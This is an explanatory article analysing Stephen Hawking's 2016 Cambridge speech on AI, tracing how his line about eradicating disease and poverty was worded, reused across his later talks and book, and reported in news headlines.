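# Stephen Hawking's 2016 remark that AI might help "eradicate disease and poverty"

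## What Hawking said in Cambridge on 19 October 2016

On 19 October 2016 the physicist Stephen Hawking opened a research centre in Cambridge with a speech of about 400 words on artificial intelligence (AI). One sentence mentioned disease and poverty, and people have mostly repeated it in a shortened form, in which Hawking said that AI might eradicate both. The wording in the transcript is different, which affects how much hope one can fairly attribute to him.

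Hawking, who died in March 2018 aged 76, worked on black holes and the origin of the universe. He held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge, once Isaac Newton's, from 1979 to 2009, and his *A Brief History of Time* (1988) stayed on the Sunday Times bestseller list for 237 weeks. The University of Cambridge's *Professor Stephen Hawking 1942 - 2018* recounts that motor neurone disease, diagnosed when he was a student, eventually left him using a wheelchair and speaking through the computerised voice that most people knew him by. AI was outside his field, and he spoke about it as a famous scientist who had long worried about it.

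The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (the Centre), which studies the effects of AI on human life, hosted Hawking. The philosopher Huw Price, its academic director at the launch, described its core funding as a ten-year grant of £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research (Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*). The Centre opened at Cambridge with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. In a notice the day before the launch, the University of Cambridge (2016) called it the first centre of its kind to examine "both risks and benefits, short and long term".

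Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex who had worked on AI for more than fifty years and sat on the Centre's advisory board, also spoke. In a prepared comment printed in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, she called AI "hugely exciting" and useful for "important social problems", but warned that its limitations "present grave dangers given uncritical use". She told the reporter of the BBC's *Stephen Hawking - will AI kill or save humankind?* that she was not worrying about imminent extinction, and she was less convinced than Hawking that AI was advancing very fast. Her more immediate worry was the enthusiasm, especially in Japan, for having robots look after the elderly and the sick, which she said she was "scared" of.

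Boden had held this position for some time. According to the abstract of her Cambridge lecture the year before, *Human-level AI* (Boden 2015), human-level AI "isn't on the horizon" and may never arrive, partly because computers are bad at judging what is relevant. Progress in the ten years after the launch was closer to what Hawking expected than to what Boden did. The two also disagreed about whether a machine could have wishes. Hawking thought that AI might develop a will of its own. Boden said of such machines in a British Academy interview, *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence* (2018): "They don't want anything, they do what they are designed to do."

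### The speech in order

Hawking gave lectures by sending saved text to his speech synthesiser one sentence at a time, and by his own account he tried a lecture out and polished it first (Bell, *Stephen Hawking's Eternal Voice*). Assuming he did the same here, he chose words such as "perhaps", "surely" and "aim" deliberately, and it is reasonable to interpret the speech by them. The commas are a less reliable guide to his meaning. A note above another of his talks, *Sightsavers Speech* (Hawking 2017), warns that its punctuation may be incorrect so that the synthesiser gets the pronunciation and timing right, and the Cambridge text has similar stray commas.

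The Centre's official transcript, Hawking's *LCFI Launch* (2016), has eight short paragraphs and 412 words. The magazine The Long and Short published the same text in full the next day as *'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'* (2016), so there is little doubt about what he said.

Hawking began by joking that people spend a great deal of time studying history, which is "mostly the history of stupidity", so it was a welcome change that someone would study the future of intelligence instead. He then credited human intelligence with everything civilisation has achieved, from fire and farming to an understanding of the cosmos.

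The speech's only real argument is two sentences in the third paragraph. Hawking said he believed that there is "no deep difference" between what a brain and a computer can achieve, and concluded that computers can, "in theory", match human intelligence and exceed it. He gave no grounds for the premise and did not say when computers might do this.

Hawking next said that AI research was "now progressing rapidly" and attracting large investments. He cited two landmarks as signs of what was to come: self-driving cars and a computer's victory at the board game Go. Only months earlier, Google's program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the most decorated players in the game's history, by four games to one. Hawking then predicted that the achievements so far "will surely pale" against those of the coming decades.

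The fifth paragraph is about benefits (the hopeful passage, in what follows) and the sixth is about dangers. In the seventh, Hawking summed up with the "best or worst" line, that powerful AI will prove "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", and added that nobody could yet tell which. He recalled that in 2014 he and a few others had called for more research, a reference to a newspaper article he wrote with three other scientists, and said he was glad that someone had listened. He had some reason to be, since one of the three, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, now led the Centre's Berkeley branch. This is according to a news release from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. In the eighth paragraph, Hawking called the Centre's research crucial to the future of our species and wished the researchers luck.

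The University of Cambridge's fundraising page, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, quotes Hawking as saying at the launch that AI is "likely to be" one extreme or the other for humanity, "so there's huge value in getting it right". That sentence is not in the transcript. He wrote it in 2015, in answers to questions on Reddit, which the Future of Life Institute's *hawking reddit ama on ai* reproduces. At the launch he said "will be" rather than "likely to be".

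The speech gave slightly more words to AI's benefits than to its dangers. The paragraph on benefits has 88 words, about a fifth of the whole, and the paragraph on dangers has 65, about a sixth. Length is a crude measure, and the dangers are probably easier to remember because they come later and lead straight into the "best or worst" line. The benefits were still a substantial part of the speech, but disease and poverty got very little space. The sentence about them has 11 words, compared with 29 for the one about repairing nature.

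### How strong the hope was

Hawking began the hopeful passage by calling the potential benefits "huge." He then said, "We cannot predict what we might achieve" once AI amplifies human minds. He went on to express two concrete hopes, which he worded quite differently from each other.

Hawking said that "perhaps", with the tools of the new technological revolution, "we will be able to undo some of the damage" that the last one, industrialisation, had done to nature. The claim is about what people will be able to do, and he hedged it twice, with "perhaps" and "some".

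On disease and poverty, Hawking dropped both hedges, saying "surely we will aim to finally eradicate disease and poverty". He was confident that people would aim to do this, but he did not claim that they would be able to, as he just had, with hedges, about the damage to nature. The sentence is about what "we" will do and does not mention AI. Only the surrounding sentences connect the aim with AI.

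"Surely" adds less certainty than it seems to. Suzuki (2012), in *A corpus-based study of modal adverbs in English*, compared six adverbs of certainty, including "surely", "certainly" and "definitely", in a large collection of British texts. "Surely" appeared with the subject "you" more than twice as often per thousand uses as "certainly" did, and Suzuki concluded that speakers have come to use it as much to engage a listener as to express how certain they are. Linguists Suzuki cites found that speakers use it to seek agreement when they expect some opposition. At the start of a clause it tends to introduce an opinion about what is likely or desirable, while in the middle it mostly adds emphasis. Downing (2001), in *"Surely you knew!"*, lists inviting agreement on future courses of action as one of its uses.

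Hawking used "surely" both in the middle of a clause and at the start of one. In "will surely pale" it strengthens a prediction about technology. In "surely we will aim" its sense is close to "we will all want this, won't we?" Even if it is read as plain certainty, Hawking was certain only that we would aim to eradicate disease and poverty.

One can therefore read the sentence as only a statement of intent. Hawking used the verb "aim", had declined to make a prediction two sentences earlier, and named no disease, method or date. A later version of the speech, as quoted in the magazine Factor, also supports this reading, since he left out "surely" but kept "we will aim".

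A listener would have gathered from the context that Hawking thought the goal attainable, or at least much more attainable with AI than without it, and it is hard to believe that he did not intend this. He listed it among potential benefits that he had just called huge, and an aim that nobody could ever reach would be an odd benefit to list. The word "finally" also suggests that an old ambition might now come within range. The next sentence, "Every aspect of our lives will be transformed", is unhedged.

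In a 2017 talk to Sightsavers, a charity that treats tropical diseases, Hawking described lymphatic filariasis, a disabling infection, as "eradicable, or potentially eradicable". He told the charity's staff that with enough determination "success can be within our grasp", though he warned that the last mile is always the most difficult. He therefore regarded at least some goals of this kind as realistic, but the means he had in mind were drug treatment, including a medicine his father had helped to develop, and patient work in villages. He did not mention AI. In public health, eradication means bringing a disease permanently to zero cases worldwide, and elimination is a lesser target. Hawking used the two words in the talk as if they meant the same thing, so the strict definition should not be read into what he said in Cambridge.

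The most plausible account combines the two readings. Hawking stated an aim, and by listing it as a benefit he implied, but did not say outright, that AI could make it achievable. He did not say that people would succeed or that AI would do the work.

The paragraph on dangers limits the hope further. The hopeful passage ends by saying that success in creating AI may prove "the biggest event in the history of our civilisation", and the next paragraph opens by warning that "it could also be the last", unless people learn to avoid the risks. "It" still refers to success, so the research works in both the good outcome and the bad one, and the difference is whether people have learned to handle the result. The hope of ending disease and poverty depends on that condition, as does everything else in the passage.

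He then listed the dangers: autonomous weapons, "new ways for the few to oppress the many", great disruption to the economy, and an AI whose will conflicts with ours. Hawking did not make the connection explicitly, but oppression and economic disruption could both make people poorer, so AI could also worsen the poverty it might help eradicate.

The grammatical subject also changes, from nearly always "we" in the hopeful passage ("we might achieve", "we will be able to undo", "we will aim") to AI in the list of dangers, where it "will also bring dangers", will disrupt the economy and "could develop a will of its own". Apart from the hostile will, Hawking stated these dangers with fewer qualifications than any particular benefit. Stephen Cave, the Centre's director, described the good case in similar terms that day, telling the news agency AFP that AI need not replace people and could be seen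 "as enhancing us" (Guihaire (2016), in *Stephen Hawking opens British artificial intelligence hub*).

The popular paraphrase, that AI "might eradicate disease and poverty", loses most of this. It makes AI the subject where Hawking said "we", and it turns an aim into a result. It also replaces his "surely" with "might", which sounds more cautious even though the paraphrase claims more than he did. The only "might" in the transcript is in the sentence about what cannot be predicted. Saying that AI might *help* eradicate them is better, because it leaves the main role to people and comes close to what the passage implies, but it still leaves out the verb "aim". A short version that kept to the transcript would be that Hawking expected people to aim, with AI's help, to end disease and poverty.

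## Where the words came from and how Hawking reused them

Much of the hopeful passage in Hawking's remarks at the Cambridge launch goes back to a newspaper article that he and three other scientists published in the spring of 2014. Versions of the passage kept appearing under his name until after his death, and the sentence about disease and poverty changed almost every time. Comparing the versions helps to show what he meant by it in 2016 and how settled his view was.

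His co-authors in 2014 were the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek (2014) published the article in the Huffington Post in April and, slightly reworded, in The Independent on 1 May, as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. *Transcendence* was a Hollywood film about AI that was then in cinemas. The four argued against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was seriously studying the risks. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were advisers to one of those institutes, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to a notice from the University of Cambridge (2014). The article was a call for more research, and its few lines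 on benefits helped to show how much was at stake.

In January 2015 Hawking signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which reused some of those lines. After the Cambridge speech he spoke by video to the Global Mobile Internet Conference in Beijing and to Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. The last version is in *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, a chapter of his book *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, which came out seven months after he died.

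| Date | Occasion | Authors | On disease and poverty | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April and May 2014 | Newspaper article | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark, Wilczek | Ending "war, disease, and poverty would be high on anyone's list" | First version |
| January 2015 | Open letter | Future of Life Institute; Hawking signed | Ending them is "not unfathomable" | No mention of war; a possibility instead of a priority |
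| 19 October 2016 | Cambridge speech | Hawking | "surely we will aim to finally eradicate disease and poverty" | A priority again; repair of nature is new |
| 27 April 2017 | Beijing talk | Hawking | "not unfathomable" | The letter's wording again; repair of nature comes up twice |
| 6 November 2017 | Lisbon talk | Hawking | "We will aim to finally eradicate disease and poverty" | The Cambridge wording without "surely" |
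| October 2018 | Book | Hawking; colleagues and family completed it | "The eradication of disease and poverty is possible" | The letter's paragraph with a firmer claim |

In the 2014 article, in Cambridge and in Lisbon, the sentence is about what people want, while in the open letter, in Beijing and in the book, it is about what could happen. "Surely we will aim to" is probably a rewording of "high on anyone's list", with "surely" replacing "anyone's" as the word that assumes everybody agrees. This supports reading the Cambridge sentence as a statement of a shared aim. Hawking had signed the letter 21 months earlier and could have used its version in Cambridge. He did use it in Beijing six months later, so he was evidently willing to make both claims.

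"Not unfathomable" commits a signatory to very little, since it literally means only that one can imagine disease and poverty ending. The vagueness was probably useful, because the signatories disagreed about a great deal. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who had long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, AI researchers who thought such fears were exaggerated. Huw Price, later the Centre's academic director, and Margaret Boden, who spoke at its launch, also signed.

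It is unclear how much of the letter Hawking wrote, if any. He said in Beijing that the Future of Life Institute had drafted it, and the letter lists Tegmark as its contact. AI Magazine later printed it as the work of Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues (2015), without Hawking. But the ten people credited are the first ten on the institute's list of signatories, so the credit is weak evidence of who wrote it. The signatories did not explain why the sentence no longer mentioned war, and Hawking never added it back.

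### How the 2014 article became the speech

In 2014 the four authors wrote, "Success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history." In Cambridge, Hawking said that it "could be the biggest event in the history of our civilisation". The sentence is recognisably the same, but Hawking changed "would" to "could". Both texts follow this with a warning that it might also be the last.

The sentence on recent progress changed more. In 2014, Hawking and his three co-authors listed as landmarks self-driving cars, "a computer winning at Jeopardy!" (an American television quiz) and the digital assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana, and called them "merely symptoms of an IT arms race". By 2016, Hawking had replaced the quiz with Go, dropped the assistants and the mention of an arms race, and called the landmarks "signs of what is to come".

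At least one edit made the text less cautious. The 2014 article has such achievements "probably pale" against those of the coming decades, while the University of Cambridge's transcript of the 2016 speech has "surely pale". Hawking now sounded surer that AI would advance a long way, but less sure how much its success would matter. Changes to single adverbs and modal verbs are weak evidence that he had changed his mind. They may reflect what he had seen in two years of rapid progress, or he may just have liked the sound of the new sentence.

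Of the three hopes in the speech, only the hope of repairing nature has no counterpart in the article or the letter, both of which had other authors. It also appears in both of Hawking's 2017 talks and in the book. It is probably the part of the hopeful passage that was most his own, although the hopes about disease and poverty have become better known.

### The talks in Beijing and Lisbon

Hawking's talk opened the Beijing conference on 27 April 2017, as CGTN's *Will AI really lead to human extinction, as Hawking suggested at GMIC?* (2017) reported. Zhishifenzi, a Chinese science site, printed the full English text with a translation as *霍金最新演讲* ("Hawking's latest speech", 2017). He reused most of the Cambridge passage but skipped the sentence about disease and poverty, which came between the one about nature and the one saying that every aspect of our lives would be transformed. He had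 already covered disease and poverty in the paragraph he borrowed from the open letter.

Earlier in the talk, while describing the letter, Hawking said that AI "has the potential to eradicate disease and poverty", but that researchers must work to create AI that people can control. This sentence is not in the letter. Its subject is AI, as in the popular paraphrase of his Cambridge remark. That paraphrase is a poor report of what he said in Cambridge, but it is close to what he said in this talk six months later.

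In Lisbon, Hawking repeated the shorter form of the Cambridge sentence, which Startup Reporter's *Stephen Hawking Delivers Keynote at Web Summit Opening Night* (2017) quotes. He had said in Cambridge that AI "will bring great disruption to our economy", but in Lisbon, according to Ingham's *The Rise of Powerful AI* (2018), he said only that it "could". He also added a warning that an AI with a will of its own could destroy us.

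### The "best or worst" line

The "best or worst" line also comes from the 2014 article, where it was part of the complaint about neglected research. In *We should take Skynet seriously*, Wei quotes the Huffington Post version, in which the authors say that humanity faces "potentially the best or worst thing ever to happen" to it, yet little serious research is under way. The Independent's version ends "to happen to humanity in history", so Hawking's later line is closer to the Huffington Post's.

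Hawking turned the phrase into a forecast in October 2015, when he answered questions on Reddit. A student asked whether he was worried about current systems or the distant future. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the answers, he replied that he meant the future, and that researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would arrive. The "likely to be" version of the line comes from the same answer. He repeated the firmer "will be" from the Cambridge speech when he spoke in Beijing and Lisbon. The book uses "would be" and refers to super-intelligent AI, a narrower claim than one about powerful AI in general.

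As Hawking's wording changed from "potentially" to "likely" to "will be", it left less and less room for an outcome in between, such as an AI that does a lot of good and a lot of harm. Hawking did not argue for ruling this out. The 2014 article comes closest to an argument when it says that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". If machines far more capable than people are either under control or not, perhaps the results would lie near the extremes. But this applies only to such machines, and Hawking's summary in Cambridge covered "powerful AI" without saying how powerful.

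Hawking may not have coined the line. On his profile page at the Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark says he is convinced that AI will end up as either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. The two men shared other text as well. Hawking's endorsement of Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*, reproduced on the book's publicity page, opens with the last sentence of the Huffington Post article, almost unchanged. Because the original article had four authors, the published versions don't show who thought of the phrase first.

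### How hopeful Hawking was

In Lisbon, Hawking said "I am an optimist" and that he believed people could create AI "for the good of the world". The Irish Times' *AI might be best and worst thing to happen to humanity* also reports this wording. As in Cambridge, he attached a condition: people needed to be aware of the dangers, identify them and prepare well in advance. In the same talk he said that AI could be the worst event in the history of our civilisation. *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All* (Detrick, 2017) reports that he had told the magazine Wired the week before that AI would eventually replace humans entirely.

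Hawking's remarks in Beijing were just as mixed. He called himself "at heart an optimist" and said the potential benefits were huge. But he also said "I am not so sure" about some people's belief that humans can stay in command for "a decently long time" and that AI's potential to solve many of the world's problems will be realised. Computerworld's report on the video includes both the optimism and the doubt, so neither is a transcription error.

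The opinion Hawking doubted came from a BBC news story about him. In December 2014, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported his warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". It also quoted a more optimistic expert, Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter believed that we would stay in charge "for a decently long time" and that the technology's potential to solve many of the world's problems would be realised. Hawking repeated this opinion almost word for word in Beijing, crediting only "others".

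He also repeated, without any credit, Carpenter's remark that we cannot know whether AI will help us infinitely, ignore us or destroy us, and he used it again in Lisbon. Another Beijing sentence, in which he fears "creating something that can match or surpass humans", matches the BBC reporter's summary of his views, although the reporter may have been following Hawking's own written answers. Whoever prepared the Beijing text very probably had the BBC story to hand, so it is risky to treat every phrase in these talks as a carefully considered personal statement, although Hawking did add the doubt himself.

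Carpenter had made two claims, one about control and one about benefits, and Hawking's "I am not so sure" could apply to either. The context suggests that control worried him more. Just before that remark, he had said that AI could redesign itself ever faster, that humans would be unable to compete, and that AI might develop a will in conflict with ours. If that happened, the benefits would presumably be lost too.

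He was more confident that the problems themselves could be solved. When asked in Beijing whether anything other than an outside catastrophe could drive humanity extinct, he named overpopulation, disease, war, famine, climate change and lack of water. "These are all solvable," he said, "but so far have not been." He said "man" had the power to solve them and did not mention AI. He was less optimistic about poverty, as he had told a questioner on Reddit that the outcome would depend on whether people shared the wealth that machines produce.

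These statements suggest that Hawking thought the benefits of AI could be enormous but was unsure that people would keep enough control to get them. His views show no clear trend over time. He expressed the doubt in April 2017 and called himself an optimist both that day and in November, so the doubt in the 2018 book was not his last word.

### What the book can show

The book is weaker evidence than the talks because Hawking did not live to finish it. His daughter Lucy Hawking said in a press statement quoted by Verdict that he was working on it when he died, and that colleagues, family and his estate completed it from his personal archive. The Independent described less involvement, reporting in 2018 that the book was under discussion when he died and that the estate then decided to go ahead. In his Physics World review, *Stephen Hawking's final book*, Matin Durrani found the editing seamless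 but was "left continually wondering" whether each sentence was old or new.

Comparing the AI chapter with the earlier texts answers Durrani's question for much of it. The ant-hill comparison, in which a machine harms people through competence rather than malice, comes from the Reddit answers, and the joke about an alien civilisation sending a text message comes from the Huffington Post article. The paragraph with "The eradication of disease and poverty is possible" comes from the open letter, with light edits. The next sentence, about the biggest event in human history, dates from 2014 and keeps its original "would". Because the chapter reuses older text here, its wording isn't evidence that Hawking had grown more certain since Cambridge.

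"Possible" is a real change from "not unfathomable", but either Hawking or an editor could have made it, perhaps only to remove an awkward double negative. The chapter also leaves out a hopeful line. In Beijing, Hawking said he was aware of the dangers "but I am at heart an optimist", then went on to the huge benefits and the repair of nature. The corresponding sentence in the book goes directly from the dangers to nature. The book keeps "I am not so sure" without the optimism, so a reader who knows only the book will get a gloomier impression of Hawking than the Beijing audience did.

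In an edit that bears on poverty, the book replaces the 2014 article's warning that AI might bring "both great wealth and great dislocation" with a promise of "both great prosperity and equality". Hawking had written on Reddit in 2015 that technology seemed to be driving ever-increasing inequality, so without a draft in his own hand, the new wording is poor evidence that he had come to expect AI to reduce it.

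## How the university and the news reported the speech

Almost every headline about Hawking's Cambridge speech left out disease and poverty, but most of the articles mentioned them. About as many headlines left the outcome open as warned of disaster. The usual account, that "Hawking warns" headlines buried the hope of ending disease and poverty, is therefore only partly right. The journalist Lucy Ingham, who heard Hawking's Lisbon talk, gave a similar account after his death, writing that headlines had been "filled with predictions of doom by the scientist".

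### The university's notice and release

On the morning of 18 October, before Hawking spoke, the University of Cambridge published a notice quoting three sentences from him: the "best or worst" line, the admission that nobody yet knew which, and a remark that the Centre's research "will be crucial" to our civilisation and species. (In the speech, he said "is" instead of "will be".) The notice did not include what Hawking thought the best or worst outcome would be.

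The release of 19 October took its title from the same line. In its first sentence, the University of Cambridge cited Hawking's speech for the claim that AI "has the power to eradicate poverty and disease" or to "hasten the end of human civilisation as we know it". Both parts of the claim are stronger than what he said. Hawking spoke of eradicating disease and poverty as something people would aim to do, but the university, like the popular paraphrase, described it as something AI has the power to do. The university also left out his condition that AI could end civilisation if people fail to avoid the risks. The release came out on the evening of the speech, so some of the paraphrases may well have come from it.

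The release opens with its boldest claim, about disease and poverty, but the quotations in its body don't support it. They include Hawking's hope of repairing nature but stop just before his sentence on disease and poverty, which appears only in the transcript at the end. The university also reversed his order by putting the dangers before the benefits, and it repeated his sentence about autonomous weapons and oppression on its own near the top.

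The university's selection also leaves out the disruption to the economy and the AI with a will of its own, which is probably the most alarming idea in the speech, so it would be wrong to conclude that the university was trying to make the speech more frightening. The full transcript was attached, so any reporter who read to the end could put back whatever was missing.

### Twelve reports of the speech

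Five of the headlines in the table below mentioned only the dangers of AI. The BBC titled its video clip *Stephen Hawking warns of dangerous AI*, and the Russian state broadcaster RT ran *Robots could be the worst thing ever for humanity, warns Stephen Hawking*. The British magazine Shortlist chose *Stephen Hawking believes A.I. could be the worst thing to happen to humanity*. Business Standard ran a story from the Press Trust of India, a news agency, as *AI may be humanity's greatest disaster* (2016), and The Independent used almost the same phrase.

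Another five headlines left the outcome open. These were VICE News' *Even Stephen Hawking is unsure about what AI means for us*, TechRadar's *AI could bring the best of times, the worst of times for humanity*, Silicon's *AI Is 'Either The Best Or The Worst Thing' For Humanity*, and the headlines of The Guardian's report and the BBC's main article. The Long and Short quoted a neutral line from the speech. The table also includes The Telegraph's report as it ran in the NZ Herald, judged by its opening sentence.

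| Headline | Hope in headline or subheading? | What the article did with the hope |
|---|---|---|
| The Guardian: "either best or worst thing" | No | Quoted the full passage |
| BBC article: "will AI kill or save humankind?" | Only in the word "save" | Paraphrased it and added "the conquest of climate change" |
| BBC clip: "warns of dangerous AI" | No | Left it out of the accompanying text |
| The Independent: "greatest disaster in human history" | Yes, in the subheading | Quoted it, but lost "Perhaps" |
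| NZ Herald, from The Telegraph: opens with "the biggest disaster in humanity's history" | Not in the opening sentence | Gave it one clause |
| RT: "the worst thing ever" | No | Left it out |
| Shortlist: "the worst thing to happen" | No | Quoted the passage without the sentence on disease and poverty |
| TechRadar: "the best of times, the worst of times" | No | Quoted it and used "Eradicate disease and poverty" as a cross-heading |
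| VICE News: "unsure about what AI means" | No | Paraphrased it and added climate change |
| Business Standard: "humanity's greatest disaster" | No | Quoted the hope for nature and stopped there |
| Silicon: "Either The Best Or The Worst Thing" | No | Quoted the full passage |
| The Long and Short: "Every aspect of our lives will be transformed" | No | Printed the whole speech |

Eight of the twelve articles mentioned disease and poverty, and two more mentioned Hawking's hope that AI might help undo damage to nature. The other two, RT's report and the text with the BBC clip, mentioned no particular benefit. The proportions are rough because the twelve are not a random sample and are all in English. But a few more reports would be unlikely to close the wide gap between headlines and articles.

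The Independent had one of the most alarming headlines, which overstated Hawking's warning, but it was also the only outlet to put disease and poverty near the top. According to its subheading, Hawking thought "we can harness AI to eradicate disease and poverty", which is more than he said. The paper also dropped "Perhaps" from the quotation below the subheading, turning his tentative hope for nature into a promise.

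TechRadar, Silicon and the Press Trust of India all credited The Guardian, which had quoted the hopeful passage in full, so they had the same quotations available but used them differently. Silicon reproduced the passage, TechRadar made a cross-heading of it, and the Press Trust of India cut the quotation off after the word "industrialisation". Its report said that Hawking was "quick to highlight the positives", but ran under a headline about disaster.

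Shortlist's cut is harder to interpret. The quotation runs from the sentence about industrialisation straight to "Every aspect of our lives will be transformed", without marking that the sentence about disease and poverty is missing. The magazine was quoting Hawking to show that "it's not all bad news", so it had no obvious reason to leave out his most hopeful sentence. The gap falls at a paragraph break, and someone may have cut too much by mistake.

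RT changed the meaning more seriously by reporting that robots could develop autonomous weapons or new methods to "oppress the many". Hawking did not mention robots. He said that AI would bring new ways for *the few* to oppress the many, describing what powerful people might do with it.

The BBC and VICE News made the opposite kind of change, crediting Hawking with a hope about climate change, a phrase he did not use in the speech. Both were presumably interpreting his remark about undoing some of the damage done by industrialisation. VICE's "helping to tackle climate change" is a reasonable paraphrase, but the BBC's "conquest" overstates the remark, because he said "perhaps" and "some".

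### "Best or worst" and "greatest disaster"

The "best or worst" line was Hawking's own summary and is half hopeful, so a headline that quotes it doesn't misrepresent him, though it leaves out what the best might be. Shortlist and RT used only the negative half in their headlines, but both quoted the whole line further down.

The word "disaster" is not in the transcript, so the phrase "greatest disaster" in the headlines was not Hawking's. People could fairly call it the greatest disaster in history if success in creating AI turned out to be the last event in the history of our civilisation. But Hawking made this conditional on people failing to avoid the risks, and the headlines dropped the condition. The Independent restored it in its first sentence, writing that AI could be a disaster "if it is not properly managed".

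The phrase also spread by copying. The next day the trade site AI Business credited The Independent and headlined its own report *AI Could Be Human History's Greatest Disaster - But There is an Alternative*. The report opened with the claim that Hawking "confirms the fear raised by many". The similar headlines therefore don't show that several outlets independently judged that Hawking had predicted disaster.

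### The Lisbon headlines a year later

Hawking repeated much of the hopeful passage in Lisbon in November 2017, and the headlines again differed widely. Voice of America ran the most hopeful, *Stephen Hawking Says Technology Could End Poverty But Urges Caution* (2017), and Inquirer ran the bleakest, *Physicist Stephen Hawking: AI development 'could be worst event in history of civilization'* (2017). The headline of Detrick's Fortune article included both possibilities, that AI might end poverty or kill us all.

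As in Cambridge, the articles were often more balanced than their first lines. UPI (2017), an American news agency, opened with the "worst event" warning but later mentioned cures for diseases. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns AI could 'conceivably destroy' civilization* had the line "But it's not all doom and gloom" directly below the headline, and its reporter thought Hawking had spoken with as much optimism as caution.

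Hawking did not use the phrase "greatest disaster," which appeared in the 2016 headlines. The gloomier headlines of 2017 were selective, but they quoted a phrase he did use in Lisbon, "worst event."

Voice of America ran a Reuters story under a headline that kept Hawking's hope but did not connect it to AI. The story said "technology" could help end disease and poverty, and used "artificial intelligence" only for what people needed to control. Hawking did not make that distinction.

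### Publicity and Hawking's reputation

The university's publicity had been promoting the "best or worst" line since the day before, so it probably encouraged the headlines that used it. It can't explain the word "disaster", which it did not include. The Lisbon coverage also suggests that publicity has limited influence over headlines. Startup Reporter's account of that talk reads like the organisers' own announcement and quotes Hawking's hopeful passage first, but "worst event" headlines still appeared.

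Hawking's reputation probably mattered more. His 2014 warning to the BBC about the end of the human race had become famous. He gave it when asked about an upgrade to his communication software, which involved a basic form of AI. In the same answer, he called the primitive forms of AI developed so far very useful. Nearly two years later, The Independent and VICE News reminded readers of the warning in their reports from Cambridge, and the NZ Herald called him "one of the most high-profile sceptics about AI". Editors could expect readers to recognise a new warning from Hawking as part of a continuing story.

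The same reputation led some reporters to treat his hope as the news. The International Business Times called his predictions "far more optimistic than his previous doomsday comments", and Silicon wrote that he seemed to have "mellowed". But in the spring of 2014, months before the BBC interview, he had already put his name to the hope of ending war, disease and poverty. The reporters were comparing the speech with his most quoted sentence, and had little reason to know that he had been expressing both hope and concern all along.

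### The pull of bad news

Calum Chace (2016), who writes about AI, blamed the habits of journalism in *The Hawking Recursion*, a blog post from the week of the speech. He complained that "good news is no news" and that for about a year the papers had been full of pictures of the Terminator, the killer robot from the films. He accepted that such pictures get attention, but objected that frightening people too much makes sensible researchers cringe, so that they play down real risks or stop talking about them.

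There is good evidence that negative wording attracts readers, though the effect is small. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used experiments run by Upworthy, an American website known for its clickable headlines. Between 2013 and 2015, Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks, so a difference in clicks could be attributed to the wording. After removing unsuitable tests, the researchers had 12,448 experiments with about 53,700 headlines, which people had seen 205 million times and clicked 2.8 million times.

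In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word would bring in about three extra clicks for every 10,000 views, which could still be worthwhile for a large news site.

Robertson and colleagues had expected words associated with fear to attract clicks, but these words slightly reduced them, while words associated with sadness increased them. A Hawking headline about the end of civilisation is frightening as well as negative, so it is unclear from the study whether it would attract more clicks than a hopeful one. The researchers suggest that fear may matter more when people decide what to share than when they decide what to read.

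Two checks have supported the main finding. Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy data, reported that a technical fault had probably spoiled the random assignment in 22% of the tests. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, then used AI language models to judge the meaning of whole headlines instead of counting words. They still found that negative headlines got more clicks, but not that positive ones got fewer. If they are right, editors would not necessarily have lost readers by putting Hawking's remark about eradicating disease and poverty in the headline.

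None of this research examined the Cambridge speech, and it can't show why a particular editor chose "disaster". An editor may have wanted clicks, or may have thought a possible end to civilisation was the most important thing Hawking said.

### Whether AI news is negative in general

The evidence mostly suggests that news coverage is less negative about AI than about other subjects, contrary to what Chace's complaint implies. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to rate articles that 12 English-language news organisations published between January 2022 and September 2024. They estimated that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 41% of those mainly about something else. In China, India and the Middle East, 13% to 15% of AI articles were negative, but coverage of other subjects was also much less negative there. North American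 articles more often carried a cautionary message about AI, by 15 percentage points, but the gap fell to 5 points once the researchers allowed for the generally more negative tone of North American news.

In a study of North American AI news, coverage of healthcare was among the more positive, and coverage of politics was the most negative. So journalists do not generally avoid AI's effect on disease or treat it gloomily. However, the study includes no British outlets, and the period it covers starts more than five years after Hawking spoke.

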